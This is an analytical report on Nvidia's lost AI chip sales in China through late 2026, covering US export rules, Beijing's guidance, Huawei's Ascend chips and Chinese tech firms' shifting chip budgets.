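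According to the Korean headline, Chinese companies have secured the cards in bulk, but the article gives figures only for orders and planned production. Orders had passed 10 million cards, while Nvidia planned to make 6 million over one to two years. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their orders have good reason to order more than they need, so the order total probably overstates real demand.

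### New limits in November 2026

While Beijing was allowing a little more, Washington took two steps to tighten its rules on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad. First, at the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance extending its licence requirements to the overseas units of companies headquartered in China, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, would need a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but a Malaysian cloud company could still buy them and rent them to ByteDance.

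The rule BIS released in mid-November was aimed at this kind of rental. It takes effect after 90 days and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Because the licence applies to shipments, the effect on chips already installed abroad is less clear.

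Because of the rule, Nvidia could lose Chinese demand that never appeared in its China sales figures. When a Malaysian cloud company buys chips and rents them to ByteDance, Nvidia's customer is the cloud company.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne. The halt in shipments matters more than the forecast, because Nvidia had also assumed no data center computing revenue from China for the quarter that ended in October, and then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products there.

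One possible explanation is that Nvidia had little reason to send more H200s while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval. But small batches had been getting through, and Chinese companies wanted more, so the backlog doesn't fully explain a complete halt.

Political caution in the United States is at least as plausible an explanation for the halt. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board had just created a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and Caixin considered the new management more cautious about China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) described heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales. None of this establishes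 why the shipments stopped, and there is no report that Washington withdrew its approval.

By early December, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had decided to move part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips.

### Washington's share of the loss, and Beijing's

A US licence requirement caused Nvidia's first losses in China. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and led to a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library.

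After Washington began issuing H20 licences in the summer of 2025, Beijing became the larger obstacle to sales. In August Kress told investors that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if geopolitical issues eased, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth. She later blamed "geopolitical issues" and growing competition in China for the lack of large orders. Washington still bore some responsibility, since only a few Chinese customers had licences and the 15% charge was unsettled. But Chinese regulators were discouraging H20 purchases in those months, which better explains why even the licensed customers ordered few.

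Beijing was also responsible for most of the shortfall in H200 sales before Nvidia's halt. Nvidia had made the chips, and Washington had licensed the companies that wanted to buy them. At $20,000 each, the chips waiting in Hong Kong were worth about five times what Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter ended October 2026.

Washington never allowed Nvidia to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China. Those lost sales are harder to measure, but they could exceed all the others. Demand was clearly strong, since in October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for Blackwell servers, over three times the price of an H200 server. But Beijing might have blocked many of these sales too, because its 2025 guidance for state-funded data centers also excluded Blackwell chips.

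Losing Chinese sales reduced Nvidia's total revenue by less than those sales were worth. When Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, losing a Chinese order often frees production capacity for another customer. Kress had said in November 2025 that cloud providers were sold out of computing capacity, and Nvidia's total revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. But Nvidia has already paid to make the H200s in Hong Kong, and it will recover that money only if Beijing lets them in or it finds buyers elsewhere.

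## Did Huawei's Ascend chips take Nvidia's place?

Huawei's Ascend chips have only partly taken Nvidia's place. In the first half of 2026 Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, not far behind Nvidia's 678,000, and it almost certainly earned more there than Nvidia did from licensed data center sales. But Huawei's chips are still slower than the H200, Huawei can't make enough of them, and Chinese developers prefer Nvidia for training their largest models.

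### Shipments, revenue and market share

The most complete counts come from IDC, a market research firm whose reports Reuters has seen. Of the roughly 4 million AI accelerators IDC counted in China in 2025, Huawei shipped about 812,000 (20%) and Nvidia about 2.2 million (55%), according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Huawei's share rose to 28% and Nvidia's fell to 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

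Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 500,000 for the second half. If IDC counted the same kinds of product in both reports, most of Huawei's growth came in late 2025, before it began mass production of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, in spring 2026.

IDC's figure for Nvidia is puzzling, because Nvidia had almost no licensed data center sales in China in the first half of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC did not specify which products it had counted, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200. Nvidia supplied less of China's new computing power than its 34% share suggests if most of the 678,000 were workstation cards, and more if many were gray-market B200s.

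Only a forecast of Huawei's revenue is available. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's AI chip sales could reach $12 billion in 2026, at least 60% more than in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That implies sales of at most $7.5 billion in 2025. (The article's headline wrongly presents the 60% as market share.) Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter ended October 2026, after two quarters of very low sales, so Huawei would be well ahead for the year even if it sold only half the forecast amount.

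| Period | What the figure counts | Huawei | Nvidia | All Chinese suppliers | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chips shipped | 812,000 (20%) | 2.2 million (55%) | 1.65 million (41%) | IDC |
| January to June 2026 | Chips shipped | 572,000 (28%) | 678,000 (34%) | At least 47% | IDC |
| 2026 (forecast) | Revenue | $12 billion | None given | None given | Financial Times |
| 2026 (forecast) | Share of high-end AI chips | None given | None given | About half | TrendForce |

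In June, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described Huawei as overtaking Nvidia. That was premature by IDC's count, though probably right for licensed sales. Huawei may have moved ahead by chip count too in the second half of the year, but no count for those months is available yet. Two people told Reuters, in a March story carried by The Standard, that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, mostly after June.

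None of these figures measures computing power, and a count that treats an H20 and an H200 as equal can mislead badly.

### How the chips compare

The table below gives peak figures from Nvidia's published specifications and Huawei's September 2025 chip roadmap. Real programs run slower than the peak. Developers do much of their training with 16-bit numbers and often run inference with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.

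| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 at 16 bits; 296 at 8 bits | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 at 16 bits; 1,979 at 8 bits | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 at 8 bits | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |

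The 950PR is more than three times as fast as the H20 at 8-bit calculations but has only 40% of the H20's memory bandwidth, so which chip is better depends on the stage of inference. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, and computing speed is usually the limit. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory again for each token, so bandwidth usually limits this stage.

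A chip must read all of a model's active parameters to produce each token. If a model has 70 GB of them and serves one user, memory bandwidth limits an H20 to about 57 tokens per second, an H200 to about 69 and a 950PR to about 23. The 950PR would process a long prompt much faster than the H20 but generate the answer less than half as fast. Operators can narrow the gap by serving many users at once or by using different chips for the two stages. Huawei also planned a related chip, the 950DT, for late 2026, with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

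Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200 in performance. That can't be right for computing speed, because those two chips have the same peak speed and differ in memory. Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but warns that no one can verify it because it uses a 4-bit number format that the H20 does not support.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend processors optically and performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly as many as 300 Nvidia H200s. According to Tom's Hardware, it draws nearly four times as much power as comparable systems built on Nvidia's newer GB200. Local governments were offering cheap electricity, which lowers the cost of that extra power.

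### Moving from CUDA to CANN

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. Most AI developers rarely write code in either. They describe a model in a framework like PyTorch, which calls prewritten routines for operations such as multiplying matrices. Engineers have spent many years tuning those routines to the memory layout and processing units of Nvidia's chips.

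A team that moves a model to Ascend has to find a CANN version of every routine the model uses and write any that are missing. It must also rewrite custom CUDA code, retune how data moves between chips, and check that the results still match. Even a model that runs correctly on the new chip can be too slow to be worth using, so much of the work comes after the program first runs.

DeepSeek first wrote FlashMLA, a library of routines for the attention step of a language model, for Nvidia's Hopper chips. *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (吕, 2026) reports that DeepSeek added routines for the Ascend 950 on 26 November 2026, and that they reached up to 425 trillion operations per second in prefill. This was specialist work on one operation for one family of chips.

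Inference is easier than training to move from Nvidia to Ascend chips because the model is already finished. Engineers can send the same prompts to both systems and compare the answers. They can also move a few servers at a time and send traffic back to Nvidia if something breaks. Training adds the calculations that adjust the model's parameters, and a large run keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks. One failed chip can halt the run, and a small numerical error can spoil the model gradually, with no obvious point where it went wrong.

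According to The Standard, Huawei struggled to sell the 910C to large private technology companies, but they were happier with the 950PR, partly because it is more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software. They wanted it mainly for inference. In July 2026, Chinese chips had passed half of the market, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

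ByteDance disclosed in December 2026 that it had completed pretraining of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*. ByteDance described the work as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips, so the result does not show that the company could yet train its largest models on Chinese hardware.

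### What ByteDance bought

ByteDance was buying Ascend chips before Beijing's 2025 campaign. In 2024 it ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, an earlier model, but had received only about 30% of them when Reuters reported the order, according to Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI Chips*. It bought almost none in 2025. For 2026 it planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascend chips, according to TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese trade site Icsmart.

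That sum looks too large for Huawei's output. Reuters' sources put the price of a standard 950PR at about 50,000 yuan, so 40 billion yuan would buy about 800,000 of them, more than Huawei planned to ship to all its customers in 2026. The budget may have included complete servers and older chips, or ByteDance may never have expected to spend it all. The Information gave a more believable account in April 2026, reporting that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had together ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs and that the price had risen 20% in a few weeks.

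Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is ByteDance's other long-standing Chinese supplier. No known report gives the size of ByteDance's orders, but they can't have been very large, because Cambricon had only 5% of the market in the first half of 2026, or about 100,000 chips for all its customers.

In June ByteDance was in talks to add a third major Chinese supplier, Shanghai-based Iluvatar CoreX, according to Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026). Two sources expected Iluvatar to ship ByteDance at least 50,000 chips in 2026, mostly for inference, but the terms were not final. ByteDance was also considering Baidu's Kunlunxin chips, with no quantity reported. A broker put the average price of Iluvatar's inference chips at 12,000 yuan, so 50,000 would cost about 600 million yuan. The deal would matter far more to Iluvatar than to ByteDance, which by May was planning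 capital spending of more than 200 billion yuan for the year, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026).

There is no public evidence that ByteDance has made its own AI chip in large numbers. *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) reported in February that the company planned to make at least 100,000 inference chips in 2026 under the codename SeedChip, and eventually up to 350,000. A ByteDance spokesperson called the information inaccurate but did not say which part. In October the company was in advanced talks to buy custom data center chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek's custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). A month later Shi Yunfeng, the head of ByteDance's AI chip team, submitted his resignation,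 according to TechNode's *ByteDance's AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026).

### The 2027 budgets

On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips. The story, which cited four people, ran on AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

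Sources gave figures only for Tencent's plans. Two said it might move up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia chips and related hardware, and one said it had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips. If Tencent moved half of that, the 15 billion yuan would buy around 300,000 standard 950PRs at the March price. Tencent may instead spend more of the money with Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in, although one source expected Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier.

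ByteDance planned to spend more on its own chips and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three companies had decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce its new rule on overseas computing. They may also struggle to spend the money because, according to the sources, Chinese factories couldn't keep up with demand. Three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow.

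### Why Chinese chips are scarce

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for advanced production. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits, so SMIC prints them in several passes with older equipment. Each extra pass takes machine time and creates more chances for defects, which lower the yield, the share of chips that work. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield on Huawei's AI chips was close to 40%. That figure predates the 950PR, and yields may have improved since.

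Other Chinese chip designers have relied on foreign factories, which have become harder to use. TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders in November 2026 after new American rules stopped some companies from ordering without individual licences, according to AsiaOne. The same rules restrict Chinese designers' use of Samsung's factories, so a ByteDance chip made by Samsung would still be subject to American restrictions.

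AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that it can read data quickly. Three foreign companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei's prices reflect the shortage. Reuters' sources said the standard 950PR uses ordinary DDR memory, while a version with HBM costs about 70,000 yuan, 40% more. Huawei described the 950PR's memory in its roadmap as a low-cost form of HBM, so the bandwidth of the two versions is uncertain. Memory was also scarce worldwide, and according to Mo and colleagues, ByteDance's talks with Samsung covered memory supplies as well as manufacturing.

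*ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei, Hygon and ByteDance were also competing for packaging substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server. It relays a claim that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. ByteDance had hoped to spend that much on Nvidia chips in 2026, and the figure seems implausible for one component.

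### Does protecting Chinese chipmakers help?

Supporters of Beijing's policy argue that chipmakers need customers before their products are competitive. Sales pay for the next design, and customers' engineers find faults that the chipmaker's own tests miss. Iluvatar, for example, had mainly supplied government procurement projects, which brought it 1 billion yuan in revenue in 2025. A year later it was negotiating with ByteDance. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026.

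The 950PR is weaker evidence for protection than it first appears. Large private companies mostly declined to buy the 910C despite the government's campaign, and Huawei then made the 950PR easier to use with their existing software. Customers who could refuse may have helped Ascend more than captive ones would have. Once Huawei was selling everything it could make, more protected demand could raise its prices but not quickly increase its output.

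Chinese AI developers faced delays when an American rule cut off their access to Nvidia chips abroad. AsiaOne reported that Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model and that Moonshot AI warned the time between its major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Although Beijing did not cause these delays, they show how poorly Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's in late 2026. Any Chinese restriction that keeps Nvidia chips out has a similar effect.

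The losses also come before the gains. A developer loses computing power immediately, while a chipmaker may need years to turn extra revenue into better chips. The policy could therefore succeed by 2030 and still have set back the models Chinese companies released in 2026.

### Guidance, US curbs or a general shortage?

Beijing's guidance probably helped Ascend most among state-backed buyers. Khaleej Times reported that local governments built many AI computing centers in 2025 with implicit instructions to buy Chinese. Huawei's shipments grew fastest in the second half of that year, as the guidance was tightening, but ByteDance bought almost no Ascend chips and other large private companies were reluctant to buy them. Much of the growth must have come from other customers, most obviously the state.

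American limits and ByteDance's own need for computing power seem to have mattered more at first than pressure from Beijing. TechNode attributed the 40 billion yuan plan to the loss of H20 supply in April 2025 and to rapid growth in use of Doubao and Volcano Engine. Washington caused that loss, though Beijing later helped prolong it by discouraging H20 purchases. Feng reported that by May 2026 ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget to reduce geopolitical risk and to heed Beijing's call.

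Companies seem to have bought Ascend chips mainly because chips were scarce and they took whatever they could get. The same companies that ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs in the spring ordered more than 3 million Nvidia workstation cards by October. If guidance were the main reason they bought Ascend chips, they should have lost interest in Nvidia as they ordered more from Huawei. ByteDance's order for 910Bs in 2024 also suggests that scarcity was the main reason.

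Nvidia's lost sales may have added little to Huawei's. The H200s in Hong Kong slightly outnumbered all the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, but Huawei was already short of chips to sell. Letting the H200s into mainland China might therefore have lowered the price of an Ascend chip without much reducing the number sold.

American policy best explains the 2027 budget shift. Companies began revising their plans after Washington restricted their overseas computing in November, and how much they shift depends on how Washington enforces the rule. Beijing had already been asking them to buy Chinese chips for more than two years, yet they had still budgeted tens of billions of yuan for Nvidia.
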